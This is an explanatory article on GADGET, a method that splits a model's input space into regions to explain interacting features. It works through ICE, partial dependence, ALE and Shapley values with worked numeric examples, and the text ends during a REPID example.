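# GADGET: splitting a model's input space into regions to explain features that interact

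## What is a feature effect, and why can its average mislead?

GADGET, short for generalized additive decomposition of global effects, is a method for explaining how a machine learning model uses its inputs. It divides the data into a few regions with simple descriptions, such as "working days" and "other days", and draws separate explanatory curves in each. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* because the usual practice of drawing one average curve per input for the whole dataset can misrepresent a model whose inputs interact.

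Suppose a model predicts how many bikes a city's hire scheme will rent out in a given hour, using features such as the hour of the day, the temperature, and whether it is a working day. On working days demand peaks around 8am and 6pm, when commuters travel, while on other days it rises around lunchtime. Averaging over all days gives a curve on which demand rises at noon. *From Global to Regional Explanations* (2026), a research summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, points out that this curve fits neither group of riders well.

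### Individual curves and their average

A prediction model is a function $\hat f$, estimated from data, that takes the values of $p$ input variables, called features, and returns a prediction. Temperature could be one such feature. Below, $x_j$ is the feature under study, $x_{-j}$ is all the other features, and a superscript $(i)$ marks values from the $i$-th observation.

In a linear model, a feature's effect is a single number, its coefficient, so one more degree of temperature adds the same number of rentals at any hour of any day. Random forests and neural networks have no such number, so analysts feed the model chosen inputs and observe how its prediction changes. A local effect is the way a feature changes the prediction for one observation. A global effect is the average of the local effects over all the data, usually drawn as a curve. Both describe the model, and they describe the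 world only as far as the model represents it correctly.

The most direct local effect is the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve of Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. Take one observation, say a particular Tuesday at 3pm. Keep its temperature and every other feature as they were, replace the hour with each value on a grid in turn, and record the prediction each time:

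$$\hat f_j^{(i)}(x_j) = \hat f\bigl(x_j,\; x_{-j}^{(i)}\bigr)$$

Repeating this for all $n$ observations gives $n$ curves. Their point-by-point average is the partial dependence (PD) curve, which the statistician Jerome Friedman had proposed in 2001:

$$\hat f_j^{PD}(x_j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f\bigl(x_j,\; x_{-j}^{(i)}\bigr)$$

Goldstein and colleagues built an example in which the effect of $x_2$ cancels out in this average. Leaving aside random noise, the outcome is $0.2x_1 - 5x_2$, plus $10x_2$ when $x_3$ is zero or more. The slope of $x_2$ is therefore $+5$ when $x_3$ is zero or more and $-5$ otherwise. The table uses this formula as the model and shows how the prediction changes with $x_2$ for two invented observations.

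| | Prediction at $x_2=-1$ | Prediction at $x_2=0$ | Prediction at $x_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation A ($x_1=0.5$, $x_3=0.6$) | −4.9 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Observation B ($x_1=-0.5$, $x_3=-0.4$) | 4.9 | −0.1 | −5.1 |
| Average (PD) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Goldstein and colleagues drew 1,000 observations from the full version and fitted boosted trees, a model that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The PD curve suggested that $x_2$ had no meaningful relation to the prediction, but the ICE plot showed two groups of nearly straight lines, one rising and the other falling.

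The example is artificial, but the same paper found a milder case in the Boston housing data, where a random forest predicted the median home price of a census tract. The PD curve for the average age of the homes was largely flat, with perhaps a slight decline. However, predicted prices tended to rise with age in tracts whose homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall with age in the others.

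Herbinger and colleagues call this loss of information "aggregation bias". One common importance score for a feature is the standard deviation of its PD curve, so a feature whose effects cancel out scores close to zero even if it strongly affects individual predictions. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) consider such misleadingly flat curves a serious hazard in safety-critical engineering.

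If the ICE curves differ only in height, they are parallel, and the PD curve has the same shape as each of them. In the table, the value of $x_1$ raises A's whole curve by 0.1 and lowers B's by the same amount, but this shift doesn't change the effect of $x_2$. The average misleads when the curves differ in shape, and those differences come from interactions.

### What counts as an interaction

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, give the standard definition. Two features interact if the change in the prediction that results from changing one of them depends on the value of the other. For numeric features and a smooth model, this amounts to

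$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 \hat f(X)}{\partial X_j\,\partial X_k}\right)^{2}\right] > 0$$

The inner part is a mixed derivative. Differentiating with respect to $x_j$ gives the slope of the prediction in $x_j$, and differentiating that slope with respect to $x_k$ shows whether the slope changes as $x_k$ changes. Squaring stops positive and negative values from cancelling in the average over the data. For categorical features and models with jumps, differences replace derivatives. In the table, moving $x_2$ from 0 to 1 raises A's prediction by 5 and lowers B's by 5. These changes would be equal if $x_2$ did not interact with any other feature.

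A second way to put it will matter more for GADGET. If $x_j$ interacts with no other feature, the model splits into two parts:

$$\hat f(x) = h_j(x_j) + h_{\text{rest}}(x_{-j})$$

The two statements are equivalent for smooth models. When every mixed derivative involving $x_j$ is zero, the slope in $x_j$ depends on $x_j$ alone. Integrating that slope gives $h_j(x_j)$ plus a remainder that does not contain $x_j$. Each ICE curve is then $h_j(x_j)$ plus its own constant, so the curves are parallel. If the model cannot be separated this way, at least some of the curves differ in shape. The PD curve is a single line in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

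All of this concerns the fitted model. Friedman and Popescu warn that an accurate model can contain interactions absent from the process it models, particularly when some features are nearly copies of one another.

### Splitting a model into main effects and interactions

The additive split has a general form that also covers models with interactions. The functional ANOVA expansion writes a model as a constant, plus a main effect for each feature, plus an interaction for each pair, each triple, and so on up to all $p$ features at once:

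$$\hat f(x) = g_0 + \sum_{j} g_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} g_{jk}(x_j,x_k) + \dots + g_{12\dots p}(x)$$

Functional ANOVA differs from the classical analysis of variance, which tests whether the means of several groups differ. The expansion needs a side condition. Without one, parts of one term could be moved to another, and *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) notes that the same function would then have several expansions. For independent features, the usual condition is that each term averages to zero over any one of its own features.

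The terms are easy to compute when the features are independent, as Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. To find the term for a group of features, we hold those features fixed, average the model over the rest, and subtract the terms for all of the group's proper subsets. An example is $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean zero.

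- The constant is the overall mean. Independence gives $\mathbb{E}[x_1x_2]=\mathbb{E}[x_1]\,\mathbb{E}[x_2]=0$, so $g_0 = 0$.
- Fixing $x_1$ and averaging over $x_2$ leaves $x_1 + 0 + x_1\cdot 0$, so $g_1(x_1) = x_1$.
- By the same step with the roles exchanged, $g_2(x_2) = x_2$.
- What remains after subtracting these is the pure interaction, $g_{12}(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$.

When the features are independent, the terms are also uncorrelated, so their variances add. If both features are uniform between −1 and 1, each main effect has variance 1/3 and the interaction has variance 1/9. The interaction accounts for one seventh of the predictions' variance.

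The ICE curve of $x_1$ for observation $i$ is $x_1 + x_2^{(i)} + x_1x_2^{(i)}$, a straight line with slope $1 + x_2^{(i)}$. These slopes range from 0 to 2, and the PD curve has slope 1. The PD slope is exactly right only for observations with $x_2 = 0$, but it has the right sign for nearly all of them. In the example of Goldstein and colleagues, the main effect of $x_2$ was zero, so the averaged curve was flat. How badly a global curve misleads therefore depends on the size of the interactions relative to the main effect.

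A feature's main effect depends on the data as well as the model's formula. Suppose $x_2$ has mean 1 instead of 0 and nothing else changes. Averaging over $x_2$ now gives $x_1 + 1 + x_1$, so the main effect of $x_1$ doubles from $x_1$ to $2x_1$, and the interaction becomes $x_1(x_2-1)$.

With correlated features, this simple averaging no longer isolates the pure interactions, and the expansion needs a weaker side condition. Herbinger and colleagues never compute the expansion, because their proofs only require that it exists. High-order interactions are also often small, which helps them. Ferrere and colleagues found that main effects and two-way interactions often captured most of the variance in the output across the datasets and models they tried.

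### Dividing one prediction among the features

ICE curves show how a prediction would change if a feature took other values. Shapley values measure how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give an example in which the average risk of a disease is 10% and the model puts one patient at 15%. The five extra points might consist of 2 for age, 4 for blood pressure, and −1 for current medication.

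The rule for dividing the difference comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a team. Start from the average prediction and reveal the patient's feature values one at a time. Credit each feature with the change in the expected prediction at the moment of its unveiling. Because interactions make that change depend on what is already known, repeat the procedure for every possible order and take the mean. As a formula,

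$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\pi} \Bigl[v\bigl(B_\pi \text{ and } j\bigr) - v\bigl(B_\pi\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The sum runs over all $p!$ orders $\pi$ in which one can reveal the features. $B_\pi$ is the set of features that come before feature $j$ in the order $\pi$, and $v$ of a set is the average prediction when the features in that set keep the observation's values and the others vary. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought several earlier explanation methods under this scheme and named the resulting quantities SHAP values, for Shapley additive explanations. The computation needed for exact values grows quickly with the number of features, so software mostly relies on approximations or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

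For $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ there are only two orders. If $x_1$ comes first, it moves the expected prediction from 0 to $x_1$. If it comes second, it moves the prediction from $x_2$ to $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, a change of $x_1 + x_1x_2$. The mean of the two is

$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2$$

Feature 1's share is its whole main effect plus half of the interaction, and feature 2's share is the other half. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the prediction is 2, and the shares are 1.25 for $x_1$ and 0.75 for $x_2$. When features are independent, each interaction is divided equally among the features in it, so a three-way interaction contributes a third to each.

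Each Shapley value describes a single observation. A SHAP dependence (SD) plot shows a feature's effect across the data as a scatter plot of its Shapley values against its own values. In the example, all points would lie on the line $\phi_1 = x_1$ if there were no interaction, but the interaction makes the points at $x_1 = 1$ range from 0.5 to 1.5, depending on $x_2$. This vertical spread indicates an interaction, as diverging lines do in an ICE plot. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) shows such a plot for systolic blood pressure, where the interaction with age accounts for most of the spread.

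An SD plot has no built-in average line, but fitting a smooth curve through its points or reading off their trend is a form of averaging, so it can mislead in the same way as a PD curve.

### Correlated features and accumulated local effects

PD curves have another weakness. The formula combines every grid value of $x_j$ with the other features of every observation. If the model uses both month and temperature, the PD curve for temperature includes predictions for January nights at 30 degrees. The data contain no such nights, so training did not constrain the model's predictions there. Predicting at combinations the data hardly contain is called extrapolation, and ICE curves involve it as much as their average, the PD curve, does.

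Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, measured how far PD curves can be off, using data where the true effects were known. The 200 observations lay close to the line $x_2 = x_1$, and the outcome was $x_1 + x_2^2$. A decision tree fitted to them gave a PD curve for $x_1$ that was much too high at small values, because the curve averaged in predictions from a corner of the plane that held no data. Apley then added noise to the outcome and fitted neural networks to 50 fresh samples. The networks predicted almost as well as the noise allowed, but on many of the samples their PD curves were too inaccurate to be of much use. A model can evidently be accurate where the data lie and still give a misleading PD curve, because accuracy scores don't cover its predictions in the empty corners.

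It is tempting to repair PD by averaging, at each value of $x_1$, only over observations that really have an $x_1$ nearby. That avoids the empty corners but mixes up the features. Where $x_1$ is large, $x_2$ is large too, so the curve for $x_1$ absorbs part of the effect of $x_2$. Apley's accumulated local effects (ALE) get round this by averaging changes in the prediction instead of predictions:

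1. Cut the range of $x_j$ into $K$ intervals with edges $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$, for instance so that each holds about the same number of observations.
2. For every observation in an interval, predict twice, once with $x_j$ at the upper edge and once at the lower edge. Leave its other features alone, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the leftmost interval to the one that contains the value of interest.
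5. Shift the whole curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

Before the final shift, the estimate is

$$\hat f_j^{ALE}(x_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x_j)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\; x_j^{(i)} \in (z_{k-1},\, z_k]} \Bigl[\hat f\bigl(z_k, x_{-j}^{(i)}\bigr) - \hat f\bigl(z_{k-1}, x_{-j}^{(i)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $n_k$ is the number of observations in interval $k$ and $k(x_j)$ is the interval that contains $x_j$. As the intervals shrink, each difference, divided by the interval's width, approaches the derivative of the model with respect to $x_j$. That derivative is the local effect in ALE.

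Each observation moves only to the edges of its own interval, so every prediction stays close to real data. Subtracting one prediction from the other keeps the effects of different features from mixing. In Apley's example, $(z_k + x_2^2) - (z_{k-1} + x_2^2) = z_k - z_{k-1}$, so $x_2$ drops out. For the neural networks, the ALE curves came close to the true effects on all 50 samples. ALE also takes less computation, since it needs two predictions per observation, while PD needs one for every grid value. With 50 grid values, PD needs 25 times as many predictions.

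ALE does not remove aggregation bias, though. If observations A and B both fall into an interval of $x_2$ that is 0.2 wide, their differences are $+1$ and $-1$, so the average is 0 and the accumulated curve stays flat.

When features are correlated and interact, even the meaning of a single feature's effect curve is uncertain. For $f = x_1x_2$, where both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, Apley points out that the PD curve of $x_1$ is flat while its ALE curve is a parabola. The slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages $\rho x_1$ among observations with a given $x_1$. Accumulating and centring that average gives the ALE curve, $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$. Either curve is defensible, but Apley considers the choice largely academic because main effects should not be read on their own when the interaction is this strong.

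### Between one curve and thousands

Individual ICE curves show variation that the average hides, but they can be hard to read. A dataset with ten thousand hours of bike rentals gives ten thousand curves for each feature, and *VINE* (2019) observes that the lines in such plots tend to overlap until interesting ones disappear. More importantly, the curves show that the effect varies but not which other features it depends on. Colouring the curves by a second feature helps if the analyst picks the right one and one is enough. Herbinger and colleagues note that clear patterns become hard to find once the interactions are complex.

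Another option is to plot two features at a time, which shows a two-way interaction in full. But Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) object in *SAILS* that the surfaces are hard to read and that one must already know which pair to plot. Twelve features make 66 pairs, and a three-way interaction does not fit on such a plot.

Regional explanations divide the data into a few groups and draw one average curve per group. For the formula behind the table, the condition $x_3 \ge 0$ separates A from B. The ICE curves of $x_2$ then all have slope $+5$ in one group and $-5$ in the other, so each regional average is correct for every observation it covers. That condition is written into the formula, but with a fitted model it isn't known in advance. An algorithm therefore has to try many candidate conditions, and to compare them it needs a measure of how much the local effects within a group still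 differ.

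## How does GADGET measure how strongly a feature interacts?

For each feature, GADGET adds up how far the local effects in a region lie from their average. If the total is zero, one curve correctly describes the feature's effect for every observation in the region. The total measures interactions only if nothing else can make the local effects differ. Herbinger and colleagues therefore state a condition that local effects must meet and prove that suitably prepared ICE curves, ALE derivatives and Shapley values meet it.

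### From local effects to a single number

Let $h(x_j, x_{-j}^{(i)})$ be the local effect of feature $j$ on observation $i$ when the feature has the value $x_j$. The analyst chooses which kind of local effect $h$ represents. A region $\mathcal{A}$ is a box in the input space, with one interval for each feature. Most of the intervals can be unbounded, so "temperature below 0.5" restricts only temperature.

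The loss compares the local effects at one value of the feature:

$$\mathcal{L}_j(\mathcal{A}, x_j) = \sum_{i \text{ in } \mathcal{A}} \Bigl(h\bigl(x_j, x_{-j}^{(i)}\bigr) - \bar h_{\mathcal{A}}(x_j)\Bigr)^2$$

The sum runs over the observations in the region, and $\bar h_{\mathcal{A}}(x_j)$ is their average local effect at $x_j$. The risk then adds up the losses over a grid of $m$ values $\tilde x_j^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde x_j^{(m)}$, leaving out any that fall outside the region:

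$$\mathcal{R}_j(\mathcal{A}) = \sum_{k:\; \tilde x_j^{(k)} \text{ in } \mathcal{A}} \mathcal{L}_j\bigl(\mathcal{A}, \tilde x_j^{(k)}\bigr)$$

The grid can consist of evenly spaced points, quantiles or a sample of observed values. Both formulas come from *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022), which used them for the ICE curves of one feature at a time.

The loss and the risk are sums, so they grow with the number of observations and grid values. A region with 2,000 observations has ten times the risk of a region with 200 if their curves diverge equally. The raw risk is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the same feature's risk over the whole dataset. *REPID* leaves out the division by $m$ because a constant factor doesn't affect which split is best. In GADGET, however, the number of grid values can change, because a cut on $x_j$ puts some of them outside each new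 region.

### Why only interactions remain

The condition on $h$ is called local decomposability, and it uses the terms of the functional ANOVA expansion. A local effect of feature $j$ may contain the main effect of $j$ and interactions that involve $j$, and nothing else:

$$h\bigl(x_j, x_{-j}^{(i)}\bigr) = g_j(x_j) + \sum_{W} g_{W \cup j}\bigl(x_j, x_W^{(i)}\bigr)$$

Here $W$ runs over all non-empty groups of the other features, and $g_{W \cup j}$ is the interaction of $j$ with the features in $W$. Write $I_i(x_j)$ for the whole sum of interactions for observation $i$, and $\bar I(x_j)$ for its average in the region. Each distance in the loss is then

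$$h\bigl(x_j, x_{-j}^{(i)}\bigr) - \bar h_{\mathcal{A}}(x_j) = \bigl[g_j(x_j) + I_i(x_j)\bigr] - \bigl[g_j(x_j) + \bar I(x_j)\bigr] = I_i(x_j) - \bar I(x_j)$$

The main effect cancels because it is the same number for every observation once $x_j$ is fixed (Theorem 2 of the GADGET paper). The argument applies whenever the terms split into a part that depends on $x_j$ alone and a remainder made of interactions with $x_j$. It still works if the terms are shifted, differentiated or multiplied by constants, and the three versions of GADGET rely on this.

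The loss measures how much the interactions vary within a region, which can differ from their size. Suppose the model contains $x_1x_2$ and every observation in a region has $x_2 = 0.5$. The interaction then adds $0.5x_1$ to every local effect, so the loss is zero. Within that region, the term behaves like a main effect, and the regional curve shows it correctly.

### Centring the ICE curves

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate the measure with the relationship $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_1X_2$ plus a little noise. The three features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. They drew 20 observations and fitted a linear model with the right terms. Leaving aside small estimation errors, the ICE curve of $x_1$ for observation $i$ is

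$$\hat f\bigl(x_1, x_{-1}^{(i)}\bigr) = x_1 + x_2^{(i)} + x_3^{(i)} + x_1x_2^{(i)}$$

The terms $x_2^{(i)}$ and $x_3^{(i)}$ violate the condition because they don't involve $x_1$. Subtracting each curve's mean removes them. Because $x_1$ has mean zero, the mean of the curve is $x_2^{(i)} + x_3^{(i)}$, and the centred curve is $x_1 + x_1x_2^{(i)}$.

The table works out the loss at $x_1 = -1$ for four invented observations, whose centred curves average −1 at that point.

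| Observation | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Raw ICE value | Centred ICE value | Squared distance from −1 (centred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.8 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.9 | −1.9 | −1.2 | 0.04 |
| C | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.16 |
| D | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −0.4 | 0.36 |

The loss is 1.20, and all of it comes from differences in $x_2$, the feature that interacts with $x_1$. The raw values also average −1, and their squared distances from that average add up to 1.64. At $x_1 = -1$, however, the terms $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ cancel, so each raw value is $-1 + x_3$. The entire 1.64 therefore comes from $x_3$, which interacts with nothing, and the raw values at this point don't reflect the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

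At other values of $x_1$, the centred loss is $1.20\,x_1^2$, so it is zero at $x_1 = 0$, where the centred curves cross, and 1.20 again at $x_1 = 1$. Summing the loss over a grid of −1, 0 and 1 gives a risk of 2.40.

A split on $x_2$ puts A and B, which have positive $x_2$, in one region and C and D in the other. The average curve has slope 1.5 in the first region and 0.5 in the second. At $x_1 = -1$ the losses are 0.18 and 0.02, and on the same grid the two risks add up to 0.40. The split removes five sixths of the original risk. The rest remains because $x_2$ still varies a little within each region.

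The proof of Theorem 4, which covers any model, follows the same steps. Any term without $x_j$ is constant along an ICE curve, so subtracting the curve's mean removes it. The main effect of $x_j$ and its interactions remain, each minus its mean along the curve.

GADGET has to take each ICE curve's mean over the current region, as another example in the GADGET paper shows. The outcome is $3x_1$ when $x_3$ is above zero and $-3x_1$ otherwise, plus $x_3$ and noise, with the features again uniform between −1 and 1. The ICE curve of $x_3$ jumps from $-3x_1 + x_3$ to $3x_1 + x_3$ at zero, and its mean over the full range is 0. After a cut at $x_3 = 0$, the curves in the upper region are all parallel, so no interaction is left there. Subtracting the old mean of 0 would leave the curves at $3x_1 + x_3$, with heights that depend on $x_1$, and GADGET would count those differences in height as heterogeneity.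 Subtracting the mean within the upper region, $3x_1 + 0.5$, leaves $x_3 - 0.5$ for every observation. Updating the means takes no new predictions from the model, because the ICE values already exist.

For the same reason, a categorical feature has zero risk in a region that contains only one of its categories. If a region contains only men, the effect of sex is a single point on each curve, and centring sets that point to zero.

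### What the risk corresponds to

No single value has a smaller total squared distance to a set of numbers than their average, so the risk is what remains unexplained when the best single curve replaces the local effects. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) makes this precise for a variant of the measure that averages the squared distances over observations and grid values instead of adding them, and then takes the square root. The result is in the units of the prediction. If the feature is independent of the others within the region, the square of this result is the lowest mean squared error that a single curve can achieve for the feature's contribution.

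In the $x_1x_2$ example, this lowest error over the full distribution is 1/9, the variance of the interaction term. Its square root is 1/3, so the local effects of $x_1$ are typically about a third of a unit from their average.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, generalise this link by comparing two measures of a feature's influence on a prediction. They compare the pure effect, which excludes all of the feature's interactions, as a centred PD curve does for independent features, with the full effect, which includes all of them, as a centred ICE curve does. *GRANITE* proves that the difference between the two effects consists only of interactions. If the features are independent, the average squared difference, summed over all features, equals the total variance of these interactions, with each interaction counted once for every feature in it.

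Correlated features make the measured interaction strength harder to interpret. According to the 2026 paper on locally additive models, an interaction with one feature can also raise the heterogeneity along features correlated with it. If the effect of the hour depends on temperature, splitting by month may reduce the risk nearly as much as splitting by temperature. The regions then capture the interaction but may be defined by the wrong feature. Centred ICE curves also have the same extrapolation problem as PD, so part of the measured spread may reflect little more than unreliable predictions for feature combinations that are rare or absent in the data.

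### Using derivatives instead of curves

GADGET-ALE avoids most of this extrapolation by taking as its local effect the derivative of the prediction with respect to the feature:

$$h\bigl(x_j, x_{-j}^{(i)}\bigr) = \frac{\partial \hat f\bigl(x_j, x_{-j}^{(i)}\bigr)}{\partial x_j}$$

Terms without $x_j$ have a derivative of zero, so no centring is needed. Only the derivatives of the main effect and of the interactions with $x_j$ remain, which proves Theorem 5. In practice GADGET uses the interval differences of ordinary ALE. The loss compares these differences among the observations in one interval, and the risk is the sum of the losses over all intervals. Each observation therefore counts once, in its own interval, whereas in GADGET-PD it counts at every grid value.

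In the example with $x_1x_2$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1 + x_2$, which equals 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4 for observations A to D. If all four observations fall into the same interval, the loss of the derivatives is 1.20 wherever that interval lies. The centred ICE curves gave a loss of zero at $x_1 = 0$ because they cross there, but their slopes differ at that point, so the derivatives still show the interaction.

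The width of the intervals affects the estimate of the spread. Narrow intervals contain few observations, so their estimates are noisy, while wide intervals can hide changes along the feature. *RHALE* (2023), an extension of ALE that reports the standard deviation of the local effects, found that choosing intervals automatically gave more accurate estimates than using a fixed size. Its algorithm makes an interval wide only where the local effects are nearly constant. *RHALE* points out that a standard deviation shows the level of heterogeneity but not its type. Two groups with opposite slopes can have the same standard deviation as a continuous range of slopes, but a single cut would remove the spread only for the two groups.

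An ALE plot has no equivalent of the ICE curves around a PD curve, so it doesn't show how much effects vary between observations. Herbinger and colleagues therefore draw the standard deviation of the derivatives as a separate curve. Around each regional PD curve, they draw a band that extends 1.96 standard deviations of the centred ICE curves on either side. This band shows how much the effects of individual observations differ and isn't a confidence interval for the average.

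### Models that smooth over a jump

Derivatives cause trouble when an effect switches abruptly. In the example where the slope of $x_1$ changes from −3 to 3 at $x_3 = 0$, the prediction should jump by $6x_1$ as $x_3$ crosses zero. A decision tree can reproduce such a jump, but a neural network usually turns it into a steep ramp. If the ramp is 0.1 wide, the derivative with respect to $x_3$ on the ramp is about $1 + 60x_1$, which is 31 when $x_1 = 0.5$ and −29 when $x_1 = -0.5$. Away from the ramp, the derivative is close to 1 in both cases.

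Herbinger and colleagues saw this in a small neural network trained on 500 observations. The standard deviation of the derivatives was very high throughout an area around zero. A cut at $x_3 = 0$ should remove almost all of the interaction, but part of the ramp lies on each side, so both new regions keep some extreme derivatives. The risk of $x_3$ therefore stays high even though GADGET has found the right place to cut.

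Their repair works as follows for continuous features:

1. After a cut, compare the derivatives of observations close to the split point with those of the other observations in the same region.
2. Check whether the standard deviation near the split point is at least twice as large as elsewhere in the region.
3. If it is, replace the derivatives near the split point with random draws from a normal distribution, whose mean and variance come from the remaining observations.

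The repaired risk is roughly what a model with a clean jump would have had. This suits an analyst who believes the ramp is an artefact of the neural network, but the ramp is still part of the fitted model, which the explanation is supposed to describe. The rule also cannot distinguish a smoothed jump from a real smooth interaction that is strong only near the cut, so it can remove real heterogeneity from the risk.

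### How Shapley values weight interactions

GADGET-SD uses Shapley values as local effects. To see what they contain, consider an interaction among $k+1$ independent features and reveal the features of an observation in random order. While any feature in the interaction is still hidden, averaging over it makes the interaction term zero. The term appears all at once when the last of its $k+1$ features comes into view, and that feature receives the whole credit. Each of the $k+1$ features comes last equally often, so on average each receives a share of $1/(k+1)$:

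$$\phi_j^{(i)} = g_j(x_j) + \sum_{k=1}^{p-1} \frac{1}{k+1} \sum_{W:\,|W|=k} g_{W \cup j}\bigl(x_j, x_W^{(i)}\bigr)$$

The inner sum runs over all groups $W$ of $k$ other features. For three features, *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) gives $\phi_1 = g_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(g_{12} + g_{13}) + \tfrac{1}{3}g_{123}$. Every term involves feature 1, so Shapley values meet the condition without further centring (Theorem 6).

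In the $x_1x_2$ example, each feature receives half of the interaction, so the distances from the average are half as large as for ICE curves and the squared distances are a quarter as large. The table compares the three versions on observations A to D. Its entries for derivatives and Shapley values apply when all four observations have an $x_1$ at or very near the stated value.

| Version | Local effect of $x_1$ | Loss at $x_1=-1$ | Loss at $x_1=0$ |
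|---|---|---|---|
| GADGET-PD | $x_1 + x_1x_2$ | 1.20 | 0 |
| GADGET-ALE | $1 + x_2$ | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| GADGET-SD | $x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2$ | 0.30 | 0 |

GADGET-SD gives complex interactions less influence on the regions than GADGET-PD does, because its weights fall with the number of features in the interaction. A three-way interaction keeps a third of its size and only a ninth of its squared size. If the weights halved every interaction instead, the comparison between possible cuts would not change.

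Each observation has a Shapley value only at its own $x_j$, and few observations share the same value of a continuous feature, so there is no simple average to compare them with. GADGET-SD instead fits a smooth spline to the points of the SD plot and adds up their squared distances from that curve. For a categorical feature, it uses the mean Shapley value in each category instead of the curve.

The spread of a feature's Shapley values can reveal an interaction that is not visible in a single value. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) considers the model $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ for standardised features with correlation 0.3. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the main effect contributes 0.4 to the Shapley value of $x_1$ and the interaction contributes −0.4, so the value is zero. Across all observations with $x_1 = 1$, the Shapley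 value is $0.7 + x_2$, which varies with $x_2$, so the loss is not zero.

The features in that example are correlated, but the derivation of the weights assumed independence. Shapley values always split into equal shares of some set of terms, but these are the functional ANOVA terms only if the features are independent. Herren and colleagues, whose formula the proof for GADGET-SD relies on, note in a footnote that earlier versions of their paper did not make this distinction clear. Hiabu and colleagues mostly resolve the problem by using a different side condition for the expansion. With it, equal sharing also holds for correlated features, as long as the Shapley values are computed by varying the hidden features independently of the revealed ones, as GADGET-SD does.

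The other common way is to draw the hidden features from their distribution given the revealed ones. This can produce heterogeneity without any interaction. Suppose the model is $\hat f = x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. Revealing $x_2$ first shifts the expected prediction to $\rho x_2$, so averaging over the two orders gives $\phi_1 = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho x_2$. At a fixed $x_1$, $\phi_1$ still varies with $x_2$, so the loss would indicate an interaction in a model that doesn't use $x_2$. Varying the hidden features independently avoids this, but it again requires predictions at combinations of feature values that are rare in the data.

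### Recomputing Shapley values inside a region

A Shapley value compares a prediction with an average over a reference dataset. After a cut, the reference for each region should be the data in that region, so the values must be recomputed. In the example where the slope of $x_1$ switches at $x_3 = 0$, the interaction of $3x_1$ or $-3x_1$ is split equally between the two features, so the Shapley values of $x_1$ have slope 1.5 or −1.5. After a cut at $x_3 = 0$, $x_1$ has a single slope in each region and no interaction remains, so the recomputed values have the full slope. Herbinger and colleagues obtained slopes of 2.98 and −3.02 from their neural network, close to the true 3 and −3. When no interactions remain, the regional SD curve is the same as the centred regional PD curve.

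Keeping the old values leaves the slopes at half their proper size. It also distorts the search for cuts when GADGET cuts on a feature of interest. The old Shapley value of $x_3$ is $x_3 + 1.5x_1$ when $x_3$ is above zero and $x_3 - 1.5x_1$ when it is below. At any given $x_3$, these values still vary with $x_1$ after the cut. The risk of $x_3$ in the two regions therefore adds up to about the same as in the whole dataset, and the measured reduction in risk doesn't reflect that the cut makes the effect of $x_3$ uniform.

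Skipping the recomputation is faster, and GADGET can still find cuts from the reduced risk of other features such as $x_1$. But it is less likely to detect higher-order interactions. Suppose three features interact and a cut fixes one of them. The other two now share a two-way interaction, and each should receive half of it, but the old values still give each a third. Since the loss squares the distances, the remaining interaction counts for only four ninths of what it would after recomputation, so GADGET underestimates the benefit of a further cut that would remove it.

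## How does GADGET find one set of regions for several features?

GADGET grows a single decision tree for all the features under study, choosing each cut to reduce their combined risk as much as possible. It extends REPID (regional effect plots with implicit interaction detection), which grows a tree for one feature at a time.

### A separate map for each feature

REPID takes the centred ICE curves of one feature and looks for the cut on another feature that leaves the curves most alike on either side. It then repeats the search within each side. To demonstrate this, Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest on 500 observations of

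$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 8X_2 + 8X_2\,\mathbb{1}(X_1>0) + 16X_2\,\mathbb{1}(X_3=0) + \text{noise}$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $X_3$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The feature of interest is $x_2$. When $x_3=0$, its slope is 16 for positive $x_1$ and 8 otherwise. When $x_3=1$, the two slopes are 0 and −8.

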